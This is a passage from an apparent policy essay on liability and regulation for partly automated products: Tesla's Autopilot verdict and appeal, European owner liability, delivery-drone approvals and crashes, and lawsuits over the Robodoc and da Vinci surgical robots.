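
### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla won the first trial over Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving “Autopilot,” but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023). But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and the driver, McGee, 67%. The victims' lawyers had argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, DW reported, and Tesla owed its third, about $42.6 million. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to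 punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee had settled separately and paid a $1,000 fine.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states, a driver with McGee's share of the fault collects nothing. Tesla would therefore usually have owed McGee nothing if he had been the one hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so a company that can show its customer was mostly to blame may owe nothing in the most common kind of fatal case, even if a jury thinks the design was defective.

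Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the jury's verdict.

Business groups supported Tesla's appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida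 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

A Florida senator proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

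### Did the verdict change the car?

Tesla made its main known changes to Autopilot before the verdict, under pressure from a regulator. In 2021 it began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years, it recalled about two million cars because Autosteer's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but released a software update that made warnings more prominent, added more checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A driver with McGee's record might well have lost access under these rules.

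After the recall, drivers could still use Autosteer on roads Tesla said it was not intended for. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 because cars with the new software had kept crashing and the agency's own tests had raised concerns. In its first investigation, the agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

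Tesla also changed how it named its driver-assistance products. In 2024 it added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", its more advanced package. In early 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided a suspension of its sales there. The state had begun that dispute years before the Miami trial. Tesla also stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada. That removed a feature at issue in the trial, but also gave buyers a reason to subscribe to Full Self-Driving.

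Tesla's handling of lawsuits has changed more clearly since the verdict. In September 2026 it settled a case over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S hit a fire engine, killing the driver and injuring his brother (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026; 凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The judge had allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The settlement was confidential, and 凤凰网 describes other settlements since the Miami verdict. These settlements compensate victims but give other companies no guidance on how much driver monitoring the law requires.

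Prosecutors may put more of the blame on drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) describes a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, at 73 miles per hour and killed a woman in her living room. The driver had fully pressed the accelerator, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The article supports involving criminal law because McGee's fine was so small. It also warns that saying a driver has "overridden" the automation can mislead, because pressing the accelerator in McGee's car left the automated steering on.

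### Dividing the cost between driver and maker

Zarra points out that a partly automated car needs care from both its maker, who has to design it well, and its driver, who has to watch it. Suppose such a car would do $10,000 of harm to other people over its life (all figures are invented). An attention monitor costs the maker $4,000 and prevents $6,000 of that harm. Watching the road takes the driver effort worth $1,000 and prevents another $2,000. Together, the two precautions reduce the total cost of care and harm from $10,000 to $7,000, the lowest possible.

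A law that always divides the cost of the harm in the same proportions cannot induce both the maker to install the monitor and the driver to watch. The maker installs it only when paying more than two-thirds of the cost, and the driver watches only when paying at least half.

| Maker's share of the harm | Monitor installed? | Driver watches? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | No | Yes | $9,000 |
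| 100% | Yes | No | $8,000 |

A negligence rule can do better. If makers pay for all the harm unless they install a good monitor, and for none if they do, they will install one. Drivers then have to pay for the remaining harm, so they watch the road. But the court has to say in advance what counts as a good monitor, and the settled cases leave that open.

Juries do not use a fixed split, and a better design can reduce the maker's share. Even if the monitor cut that share from 33% to nothing, though, the maker would save only about $2,600 in damages, less than the monitor costs. Punitive damages could change its decision. In *Benavides* they raised Tesla's bill to nearly six times its share of the compensation, and damages on that scale in every case would make the monitor worth about $15,000 to the maker. The appeal over punitive damages may therefore matter more to future designs than the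 33%. (The example leaves out insurance and drivers' concern for their own lives.)

Di and colleagues model a related problem, in which ordinary drivers share the road with driverless cars. Drivers choose how careful to be, the manufacturer chooses how safe to make its cars, and a lawmaker chooses how to divide the losses. If a tenth of cars are driverless and they mix at random, 18% of encounters between two cars involve a driverless car and a human-driven one. In the simulations, human drivers could become less careful as the roads seemed safer, which would cancel part of the benefit, and the liability rule affected how well the system worked.

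These drivers are simulated, and the model covers only fully driverless cars. Di and colleagues left out partly automated cars because modelling them would require a deep understanding of how people interact with machines. McGee's belief that his car would stop for a parked vehicle suggests that people at the wheel of a partly automated car can also become less careful.

### Why European owners may keep paying

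In *Grounding the case for a European approach*, Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that Europe's rules leave the owner of an automated car paying for failures that were not the owner's fault. In countries such as Italy, the owner is liable along with the driver, so that victims can find someone able to pay. To recover the money from the manufacturer, an owner who thinks the software caused the crash has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the accident, using data that the manufacturer understands far better. For a small accident, the technical experts would cost more than the owner could win back.

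Bertolini and Riccaboni express the owner's expected cost as

owner's own share + E × (maker's share + infrastructure operator's share)

where E runs from 0, if the courts assign every loss correctly at no cost, to 1, if the owner can never recover anything. Suppose an accident costs €100,000, of which the law in principle assigns €30,000 to the owner, €60,000 to the maker and €10,000 to the operator of a connected road. At E = 0 the owner pays €30,000, and at E = 0.8 the owner pays €86,000. Recording devices help less than one might expect. They can show that the software was driving, but a court may still have to decide whether the owner should have switched it on in that weather.

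Bertolini and Riccaboni assume that buyers consider all the accident costs, and conclude that people will put off buying automated cars until the software is much better than an average driver. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, buyers ignore part of those costs, so moving liability from the buyer to the maker delays the launch. Neither paper measured how buyers behave.

Bertolini and Riccaboni propose ending the disputes by making one party pay the victim in every case. They expect owners who must pay to want cars they can still drive themselves, and makers who must pay to build cars without controls for a human. They recognise that drivers who never pay may grow careless, so they suggest fines or criminal penalties for anyone who still has a part in the driving.

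European law has since become somewhat more favourable to owners and victims. A new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. That should lower E, but the directive does not make the manufacturer the first to pay.

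### A maker that accepted responsibility

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. Drivers could take their eyes off the road while the system was on, and Mercedes volunteered to accept responsibility for any crash the system caused. Drivers still had to take over within about ten seconds when asked, and could be liable if they did not. Under German law, a victim could also claim from the owner's insurer.

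Drive Pilot worked only in narrow conditions. In Germany it could drive at up to 60 kilometres per hour (37 miles per hour) on motorways, which in practice meant traffic jams. In California and Nevada it could drive at up to 40 miles per hour, and only in daylight and heavy traffic on approved highways. Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 kilometres per hour in 2025, but only in the slow lane behind another vehicle.

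Responsibility for crashes gave Mercedes one reason to limit when its cars could drive themselves, but there were others. International rules at first capped the speed at 60 kilometres an hour. From January 2023 they allowed up to 130, so Mercedes's lower limits after that were partly its own choice. However, a car needs better sensors and more backup equipment to drive itself safely at higher speeds.

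Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class introduced in January 2026. Few customers had wanted Drive Pilot, and it was expensive to build. The company turned instead to a driver-assistance system that also works on city streets. With that system, the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

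## Delivery drones and the wait for permission to fly

A delivery drone has nobody on board who could be blamed for a crash. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to a customer's back garden near Detroit, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and fell onto the neighbour's garage. Nobody was hurt. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that Amazon offered to help pay for repairs. A year earlier, the company had paid to repair an internet cable that one of its drones clipped in Waco, Texas, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

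Amazon owned and operated both drones, so there was little doubt about who should pay. A death might lead to a harder legal fight, but drone companies' choice of test sites suggests that lawsuits weren't their main worry. Amazon ran trials in Britain, and Google's drone project, Wing, started in Australia. Both countries hold an aircraft's operator strictly liable for damage on the ground, though American juries can award larger sums. The companies complained mostly about the long wait for permission to fly.

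### Why drones had to stay in sight

Pilots in American airspace have to watch for and avoid other aircraft. A drone has no pilot aboard, so someone on the ground had to watch it and the sky around it. A parcel service could deliver only as far as its operator could see, unless it posted extra observers along the route.

Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2012 to fit drones into the national airspace. Four years later the agency issued its first general rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, which generally barred flights beyond the operator's sight, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. A company could ask for a waiver, but it couldn't get one to carry other people's goods for payment. That required a Part 135 certificate, the kind charter airlines hold, according to ASME's *FAA Certifies UPS to Conduct First Drone Delivery Service for Medical Supplies*.

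Delivery drones could not meet some of the airline rules. For example, Part 135 requires an aircraft to carry a certificate of airworthiness on board, and the drones had none. Companies therefore need an exemption or waiver as well as a five-phase review, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. A new site could also need an environmental review, like the one the FAA completed for Amazon's base in Tolleson, Arizona, with its *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024).

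Wing received the first drone delivery certificate in April 2019. *UPS Announces FAA Certification to Operate Drone Airline* (McNabb, 2019) explains that Wing's certificate was for a single pilot, while the one UPS received in October set no limit on the size of the operation. But UPS still had to ask the FAA to amend the company's exemption before pilots in Kentucky could fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

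A manufacturer could also ask the FAA to certify the drone's design. Matternet, which made the drones UPS flew, obtained the first such approval for a delivery drone in 2022, about four years after it applied. Amazon was seeking one for its MK27 drone when the FAA exempted the company from needing an airworthiness certificate, according to the aviation site PaxEx.Aero. The exemption let Amazon start sooner, but the company had to renegotiate its conditions as the operation changed. Amazon was flying under version B of the exemption in August 2023 and version E by October 2025.

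### Amazon's tests in Canada and Britain

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, announced the drone project in 2013 and expected deliveries within four or five years. Amazon then waited more than six months for American permission to test a drone outdoors, according to *Amazon Blasts U.S. FAA for Slow on Drone Regulations* (Phillips, 2015). *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (Reuters, 2014) reported that during the wait Amazon warned the FAA it would move more of its testing abroad.

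In March 2015, the FAA gave Amazon permission to fly a drone model that the company had already stopped testing. *Amazon says US too late on drone rules* (2015) quotes Paul Misener, an Amazon vice-president, telling senators that the company had "moved on to more advanced designs". Misener also complained that the permission was more restrictive than the rules Amazon tested under in Britain, according to AVweb's *Amazon Says FAA UAS Approval ‘Obsolete’*.

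By then Amazon had a test site in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. Weiss (2015) described the location as secret in *Amazon Conducts Drone Testing in Canada While U.S. Laws Move Slowly*. Canada required a special flight operations certificate, for which a company had to describe its aircraft, crew, site and emergency plans. Canadian officials reportedly took three weeks and let Amazon fly any of its prototypes within a set area. The American permission covered only one model. Engineers who keep changing a design gain a lot from permission tied to a place rather than a model, and the public loses little if hardly anyone lives there.

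In 2016 Britain allowed Amazon to test flying drones beyond the operator's sight, using sensors to avoid obstacles, and having one person supervise several drones. The regulator wanted to use the trials to learn what rules routine flights would need. A customer near Cambridge received a delivery that December, but no regular service followed, and Amazon cut much of its British drone team in 2021. The permission covered only trials, so British rules may still have held Amazon back. But years of testing under more accommodating regulators had not produced a regular service anywhere, which suggests that the technology delayed Amazon too.

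### Zipline in Rwanda and Wing in Australia

Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. Its drones were small aeroplanes that took off from a catapult and dropped each box under a paper parachute. Each drone also carried a larger parachute that could lower the whole aircraft if something failed.

Rwanda had issued drone regulations that April. Zipline needed approval from the aviation authority and coordinated its flights with air traffic controllers. The government was also the customer, which gave officials a reason to decide quickly. In 2018 Rwanda adopted rules under which the government sets a safety level for a type of flight and the operator proposes how to meet it.

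Far fewer small aircraft fly over Rwanda than over the United States, so a drone was less likely to meet one. Many Rwandan hospitals were also hours from a blood bank by road. Rwanda could therefore reasonably approve a service that the FAA, with the same evidence, might have refused over an American suburb. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues later estimated that drone deliveries cut the amount of blood that expired unused by about two-thirds.

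Google tested Wing's early drones in rural Queensland in 2014 and later moved the trials to the Canberra area. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority approved a commercial service there in April 2019, after assessing the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. It banned night flights and restricted flying over crowds and main roads. Residents complained about the noise, and Wing developed a quieter drone.

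Wing received its American certificate the same month. AASHTO Journal's *FAA Certifies First Drone Delivery Company for Commercial Operation* quotes the FAA as saying that Wing had met its "rigorous safety requirements". The agency said it had relied partly on thousands of safe flights in Australia, so a foreign record could help win American approval. Wing's service in Virginia opened that October, only six months after its service in Canberra.

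Zipline took longer. It made its first American deliveries in North Carolina in 2020, under a waiver granted during the pandemic, and received its Part 135 certificate in 2022. In 2023 the FAA let it fly beyond the operator's sight without observers on the ground. For the busier American airspace, Zipline had built a system that detects other aircraft with microphones and steers the drone away from them. Its first drones in Rwanda had no such system. The company also chose when to enter the American market, so the FAA did not cause the whole gap between the Rwandan launch in 2016 and the American approval in 2023.

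Arizona had let Uber test cars without applying for permission. Canada, Britain, Rwanda and Australia all made drone companies apply, but the companies got a quicker answer or a clearer idea of what to submit.

Zipline passed one million deliveries in April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, and by late 2025 it and Wing had completed more than two million between them. These totals show that the services work, but calculating an accident rate would also require a count of crashes. Some drones have failed, including one of Wing's that landed on power lines near Brisbane in September 2022 and cut off electricity to about 2,000 homes.

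### What Amazon demonstrated and what went wrong

Amazon began drone deliveries in Texas and California in December 2022. It still needed human observers to watch for other aircraft, and in August 2023 it asked the FAA to let it replace them with an onboard collision-avoidance system (FAA, *Petition for Exemption*, 2023). The FAA agreed about nine months later.

To meet the FAA's requirements, Amazon says it gave the agency data on how the system was designed, maintained and tested, then flew drones near real planes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched. These demonstrations dealt with the most serious hazard, since a collision with a helicopter could kill everyone aboard, but Amazon's publicly reported accidents have involved other hazards.

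| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Test range, Oregon | Two drones collided during a test of engine failure |
| December 2024 | Test range, Oregon | Two drones misjudged their height and shut off their motors in the air |
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone clipped an internet cable |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building |
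| November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable and crashed onto a garage |

The two drones in the December 2024 crashes cut power at heights of 217 and 183 feet, according to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). Amazon's previous model had switches that detected contact with the ground, and it treated a landing as complete only if two of three sensors agreed. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that engineers left the switches out of the new model, the MK30. FAA documents still described the drone as having "redundancy for critical systems". FLYING reports that the NTSB found it had not rained, although news reports blamed light rain for the false height readings.

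Amazon was testing new software on a closed range at the time, so the tests exposed the fault before it could hurt a customer. But the FAA had approved the MK30 for commercial flights only weeks earlier, without making sure the design kept a simple backup.

Amazon paused all deliveries in January 2025 but said the December crashes were not the main reason. Dust could also confuse the drones' height sensors in the Arizona desert, where Amazon had begun delivering to customers two months earlier. GeekWire reported that deliveries would resume only after the FAA had approved the revised software, and they restarted in April. Wider use had revealed a problem that testing missed, as Kalra and Groves assumed would happen with cars.

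Regulators asked for less after the crane collisions. Amazon stopped its Arizona flights for a day and resumed them after an internal review, when both federal investigations had barely begun (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the board's records, gives the sequence of events. Amazon's staff scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 that morning and saw no obstacles. A construction crew put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and Amazon's next scan wasn't due until around midday. The first drone hit the crane at 9:49, and the second hit it while the crane's operator was still inspecting the damage.

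The NTSB's factual report does not give a probable cause. But a twice-daily scan couldn't protect a drone flying at 200 feet from a crane that can go up in half an hour. The second collision was more avoidable, since Amazon's system evidently did not stop other flights on the route when the first drone disappeared. Amazon said it found no fault in the drones and added more inspections for cranes.

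Gil lists two crashes in 2026, a year in which Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages. If that means at least 200,000, the rate is no more than one listed crash per 100,000 deliveries, although the press may not have reported smaller incidents. Amazon now makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, so one crash per 100,000 flights would mean a crash about every 17 days. At Amazon's target of 500 million deliveries a year, the same rate would mean 5,000 crashes a year, each involving an 83-pound drone. Judging whether that made the public less safe would also require counting the injuries from the car and van trips that the flights replaced.

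### The rule that is still under review

The FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, on 7 August 2025. Congress had wanted the proposal by September 2024 and gave the agency 16 months after publication to issue the final rule, making it due on 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

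Under the proposal, a company would no longer need an exemption from airline rules. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorisation. A permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, and the FAA could issue it quickly. The law firm Pillsbury says a delivery company with a permit could fly at most 100 drones, and only over less populated areas. A company that wanted to exceed either limit would need a certificate, which would involve a fuller review, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

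Every operator would need FAA approval for the area where it flies. It would also have to stay at or below 400 feet, plan for lost communications and look for hazards along the route. Staff would undergo security checks. Manufacturers would test their drones against standards that the industry writes and the FAA accepts, instead of getting traditional airworthiness certificates.

The proposal may require less collision avoidance than Amazon demonstrated. Drones would have to detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, which broadcast their position. In many areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones, although their pilots might struggle to see something so small. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

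Clearer rules could also restrict companies that already have permission. In *A rule for the future*, Wing objects that the draft rule would "significantly curtail current commercial operations". Wing has spent years negotiating terms that suit its small drones, so it has more to lose from a uniform rule than a newcomer does, though its objection may still be right. Newcomers would gain most from knowing in advance what to submit.

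### Which waits produced evidence

The nine months before Amazon's 2024 approval probably did the most for safety. The FAA saw the collision-avoidance system work near real aircraft, and Amazon had to document how it would maintain the system. The pause in early 2025 also helped, because Amazon used it to correct a fault it knew about.

The wait in 2014 and 2015 produced almost nothing. The FAA spent it examining a drone that never went into service, and outdoor tests are how developers find out whether a design is safe. For a small fleet over empty land, limits on where the drones flew mattered more than approval of each model.

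The years without a general rule are harder to judge. Flights under exemptions gave the FAA experience it could use in drafting Part 108, and a rule written in 2016 might have set the wrong requirements. But the FAA's own *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Proposed Rule to Unleash American* (2025) called the case-by-case process "cumbersome". Each company had to work out separately what would satisfy the agency. Published criteria might have saved drone companies time without letting them skip any tests, as they seem to have done for the device makers in Stern's study.

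Some of the waiting was over noise and had little to do with crashes. In College Station, Texas, residents compared the sound of Amazon's drones to chainsaws and a giant hive of bees, and the mayor urged the FAA to reject an expansion. Amazon left the city in August 2025. Noise is a fair reason to refuse permission, but delays over noise produce no evidence about safety.

Part 108 would also require operators to report their flight hours, malfunctions and any accident that causes more than $500 of damage. The FAA could then compare companies' accident rates on the same terms, so any further delay to the rule also delays those figures.

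## Surgical robots, from trials abroad to lawsuits at home

Unlike drone companies, which could go abroad to test over empty land, a company that takes a surgical robot abroad tests it on patients. The Californian company Integrated Surgical Systems (ISS) sold its robot Robodoc in Germany while still seeking approval in the United States.

In a hip replacement, a surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone and drives the stem of an artificial joint into the cavity. Robodoc, a converted industrial robot, took over the hollowing (Caetano da Rosa, *Robodoc*, 2007). Surgeons first put metal pins into the bone, took a CT scan, and planned the position of the implant on a computer. They then opened the hip by hand. The robot used the pins to match the bone to the plan and milled the cavity in about 20 minutes, while the surgeon watched a screen and could stop it. Doctors hoped that a closer fit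 would help the bone grow onto the implant and make the joint last longer.

### On sale in Germany, on trial in America

The FDA allowed limited trials in October 1992, and surgeons in Sacramento first used Robodoc on a patient on 7 November, according to *ROBODOC advances*, a blog's timeline of the approval. No equivalent device existed, so the FDA put the robot on its most demanding approval route, which required extensive studies on patients. ISS had a pilot study of ten patients and a randomised study of 140, but these did not meet the requirement.

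German law did not require clinical trials before a hospital could use a surgical robot. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified Robodoc in 1994, and an accident hospital in Frankfurt began operating with it that year. By 2004, German surgeons had used it on about 10,000 patients, 4,931 of them in Frankfurt. The hospital assured patients on its website that the robot caused no complications of its own.

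ISS knew that it needed trials, so it was avoiding a strict requirement more than an unpredictable one. But Stern found that the first device of a new kind tends to wait longer at the FDA, and the agency did change its mind about Robodoc. In 2002, nine years after ISS began its application, the FDA moved the robot to an easier review route, but by then ISS no longer had the money to take it.

### Ten thousand operations without an answer

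Some patients were left with damaged muscles or nerves and lasting pain. Erna-Maria Götz chose Robodoc in 1997 after seeing a television programme about it. Doctors later found that some of her muscles had permanently wasted away, and she lost 80% of her walking ability. In 2003 she founded a group for patients who blamed the robot for their injuries.

Robodoc could plausibly have caused the injuries. It needed a larger opening than a surgeon working by hand, which meant more bleeding, and it followed its plan rigidly, whatever tissue was in the way. Ludwig Zichner, an orthopaedic surgeon who re-operated on several Robodoc patients, thought the milling had destroyed a lot of soft tissue. But conventional hip replacements can damage nerves and muscles too, so individual cases could not show whether the robot made such damage more common.

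Supporters of Robodoc pointed to its precise planning and the close fit of the implants. A German appeal court, after hearing an expert, found the method no worse overall than operating by hand. But in April 2004 the medical advisory service of Germany's health insurers reviewed 60 publications and called Robodoc experimental at best. It found no proof that the robot was better, and a tendency towards more complications, including infections, dislocations and nerve damage. The few controlled studies done in cooperation with the FDA had not shown a greater benefit either, according to Caetano da Rosa (2008), in *Operationsroboter*.

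Ten thousand operations should have been enough to find out whether the robot damaged nerves more often than surgeons working by hand. Suppose surgeons damage a nerve in 2% of patients and the robot does so in 4% (both figures are invented). If the American study had 70 patients in each group, we would expect one or two injuries in one group and about three in the other, which could easily be chance. A trial with about 1,140 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. German hospitals used Robodoc on more than four times as many patients as both groups combined, but they did not have to compare them with a randomly chosen group. Finding out whether the implants lasted longer would have taken about 15 years, and no manufacturer could wait that long.

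### The patients' lawsuits

The lack of trials also made it harder for patients to win in court. Jochen Grund, who represented most of the German plaintiffs, told Caetano da Rosa that Frankfurt's regional court considered an increased risk unproven because no scientific article had shown one. Patients therefore had to prove that a serious error in their own treatment had caused their injuries. Nearly 200 cases were under way in 2008, and some patients had settled for five-figure sums.

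One case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. In September 1995, surgeons in Frankfurt had replaced a woman's hip in a five-and-a-half-hour operation and damaged a nerve, which impaired her leg and foot. In *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the judges accepted that doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed it against the standard treatment. But doctors must also make it unmistakably clear to the patient that the method may carry unknown risks. The Frankfurt doctors had told the woman that the method was new but had not warned her of unknown risks. She still lost, because they had warned her that a hip replacement could cause nerve damage, the injury she suffered.

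Hospitals now had a clear rule, but it came 11 years after the operation and two years after they had stopped using Robodoc. The rule may also do little for patients if a new machine makes a familiar injury more common, because doctors will usually have warned them about that injury anyway.

In December 2004 a group of German patients sued ISS in California, alleging that the company had used Germans as test subjects until it could win American approval. The court dismissed the case in 2005, ruling that it belonged in Germany, and did not consider whether the robot was at fault. Selling abroad had let ISS avoid a Californian jury as well as the FDA's trial requirement.

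### How Robodoc left Germany and returned to America

Publicity and a regulator stopped the German operations before the high court ruled. In January 2003 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published criticism from patients and doctors. On 4 May 2004 Germany's medical device regulator published a critical statement online. Caetano da Rosa says this statement triggered the robots' shutdown.

German hospitals then let their maintenance contracts lapse, and ISS shrank from 120 employees in 2000 to 14 in 2007. According to AORN's *Surgical Robots*, the company suspended operations after the Californian case ended, saying it needed capital. ISS had won that case, so damages cannot explain its collapse, though the lawsuit may have discouraged investors.

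A new owner took over Robodoc in 2007, invested $12 million and finished the trials. The FDA cleared the robot in August 2008. ISS's successor had still needed those trials after 10,000 operations in Germany, whereas Wing's Australian flights counted towards its American approval. Moving abroad let ISS sell the robot earlier but didn't produce the evidence it needed for American clearance.

### A robot that the surgeon steers

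A surgeon controls da Vinci, a robot made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical, from a console. As the surgeon moves the controls, the robot's arms copy those movements with small instruments inside the patient. The FDA cleared da Vinci for certain operations in 2000 and for removing the prostate in 2001.

Intuitive used the easier route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is similar to one already on sale. The FDA later moved Robodoc to the same route. The two devices being compared must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective. Laboratory tests are often enough, but the FDA can also ask for clinical data, and for da Vinci it reviewed a comparison with ordinary keyhole surgery. Intuitive did not have to prove that patients did better with the robot. Da Vinci was probably easier for the FDA to compare with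 existing devices than Robodoc was, because a surgeon directed its every movement.

Da Vinci had not gone through the strict review that brings protection under the *Riegel* ruling, so patients could sue Intuitive. ODT (2013) reported that by July 2013 the company faced more than two dozen suits alleging that it had trained surgeons inadequately, though it had won the first two. According to BioWorld, Intuitive had also agreed with some patients' lawyers to suspend the deadlines for filing other claims. Galasso and Luo counted 253 federal product liability cases related to Intuitive between 2009 and 2022.

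### Burns, letters and a federal warning

Some plaintiffs alleged that the robot had burned healthy tissue. Da Vinci's electric scissors use a current to cut tissue and stop bleeding. A disposable tip cover insulates everything except the blades, but if it is damaged, the current can jump to nearby tissue. Intuitive received 134 complaints about tip covers in 2010 and 2011 and filed 83 reports with the FDA, according to BioSpace's *FDA*.

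In October 2011 Intuitive wrote to hospitals about using the covers. It advised surgeons to stop the instruments from colliding, keep the current below a set limit and change the cover during long use. The company did not report the letter to the FDA, although manufacturers must report corrections meant to reduce a health risk. Inspectors visited the company in spring 2013, and that July the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) listed four unreported corrections.

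| What Intuitive changed | When | Known reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on tip covers and power settings | October 2011 | Complaints and reports of burns |
| Notice that the FDA had not cleared da Vinci for thyroid removal | October 2011 | Not given, but Intuitive knew of complaints about these operations |
| Advice on inspecting and flushing instruments and moving the robot | October 2011 | Not given |
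| New manual pages for surgery through the mouth, with a warning against use in children | January 2013 | Not given |
| Procedure for deciding which corrections to report | By June 2013 | FDA inspection |

The FDA had already told Intuitive about similar reporting failures in 2002 and 2008. It also criticised the company's design records. Intuitive knew that surgeons often cleaned electrically live instruments inside the patient, and that this had injured people. It had warned against the practice in its instructions, but could not show inspectors that its engineers had accounted for it in the design.

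Reports from hospitals led to new instructions for the tip covers, and the FDA made Intuitive disclose them. Intuitive's lawyers may also have wanted a warning on record in case of lawsuits. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EndoWrist MCS Tip Cover Accessory* (2013) attributed the problem to the device's design, but the remedy it recorded was advice to users. The recall covered nine earlier versions of the part, so Intuitive may have redesigned it before, but the entry does not explain how the versions differed. Advice costs less than a redesign and makes the surgeon responsible for avoiding the hazard. Hollis reported that the FDA closed the matter in April 2014 after deciding that Intuitive had corrected the violations.

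### Whom the manufacturer has to warn

In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist in Washington State, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci robot. Bildsten had done at least 80 conventional prostate removals, but this was his first unsupervised one with the robot. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had already had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor was severely obese and had had three such operations. During the robotic surgery he suffered a tear in his rectum. Afterwards he needed a colostomy bag and could no longer walk without help, and he died about four years later.

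Taylor's side settled with the doctors and the hospital and went to trial against Intuitive. According to BioWorld, Bildsten testified that the company had considered him ready after one day of its training and two supervised operations, but that he now knew he had needed more. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing him.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who passes the information on. The court rejected Intuitive's argument that warning the surgeon was enough for the hospital too, because surgeons have no duty to pass warnings to a hospital, and the hospital decides who may use the robot. Taylor's hospital had required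 two supervised operations, while others in the state required three or four. Experts at the trial thought surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. A hospital that understood the risks might demand more practice.

*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, perhaps because a hospital is easier to blame for ignoring a risk if it has received a warning.

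The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, although the two lower courts had applied negligence. It acknowledged that its own earlier cases had left the question unsettled. So in 2008 Intuitive could not have been sure whom it had to warn or how a court would judge the warning. A company that responded to this uncertainty with extra care could have sent the same warnings to hospitals at very little cost.

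The decision did not create a duty to train surgeons, and a new jury could still find that Bildsten's own negligence relieved Intuitive of liability. Training remains a weak point. In July 2026, the review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still described standards for authorising surgeons to use robots as an urgent priority for legislators.

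### What the adverse event reports can measure

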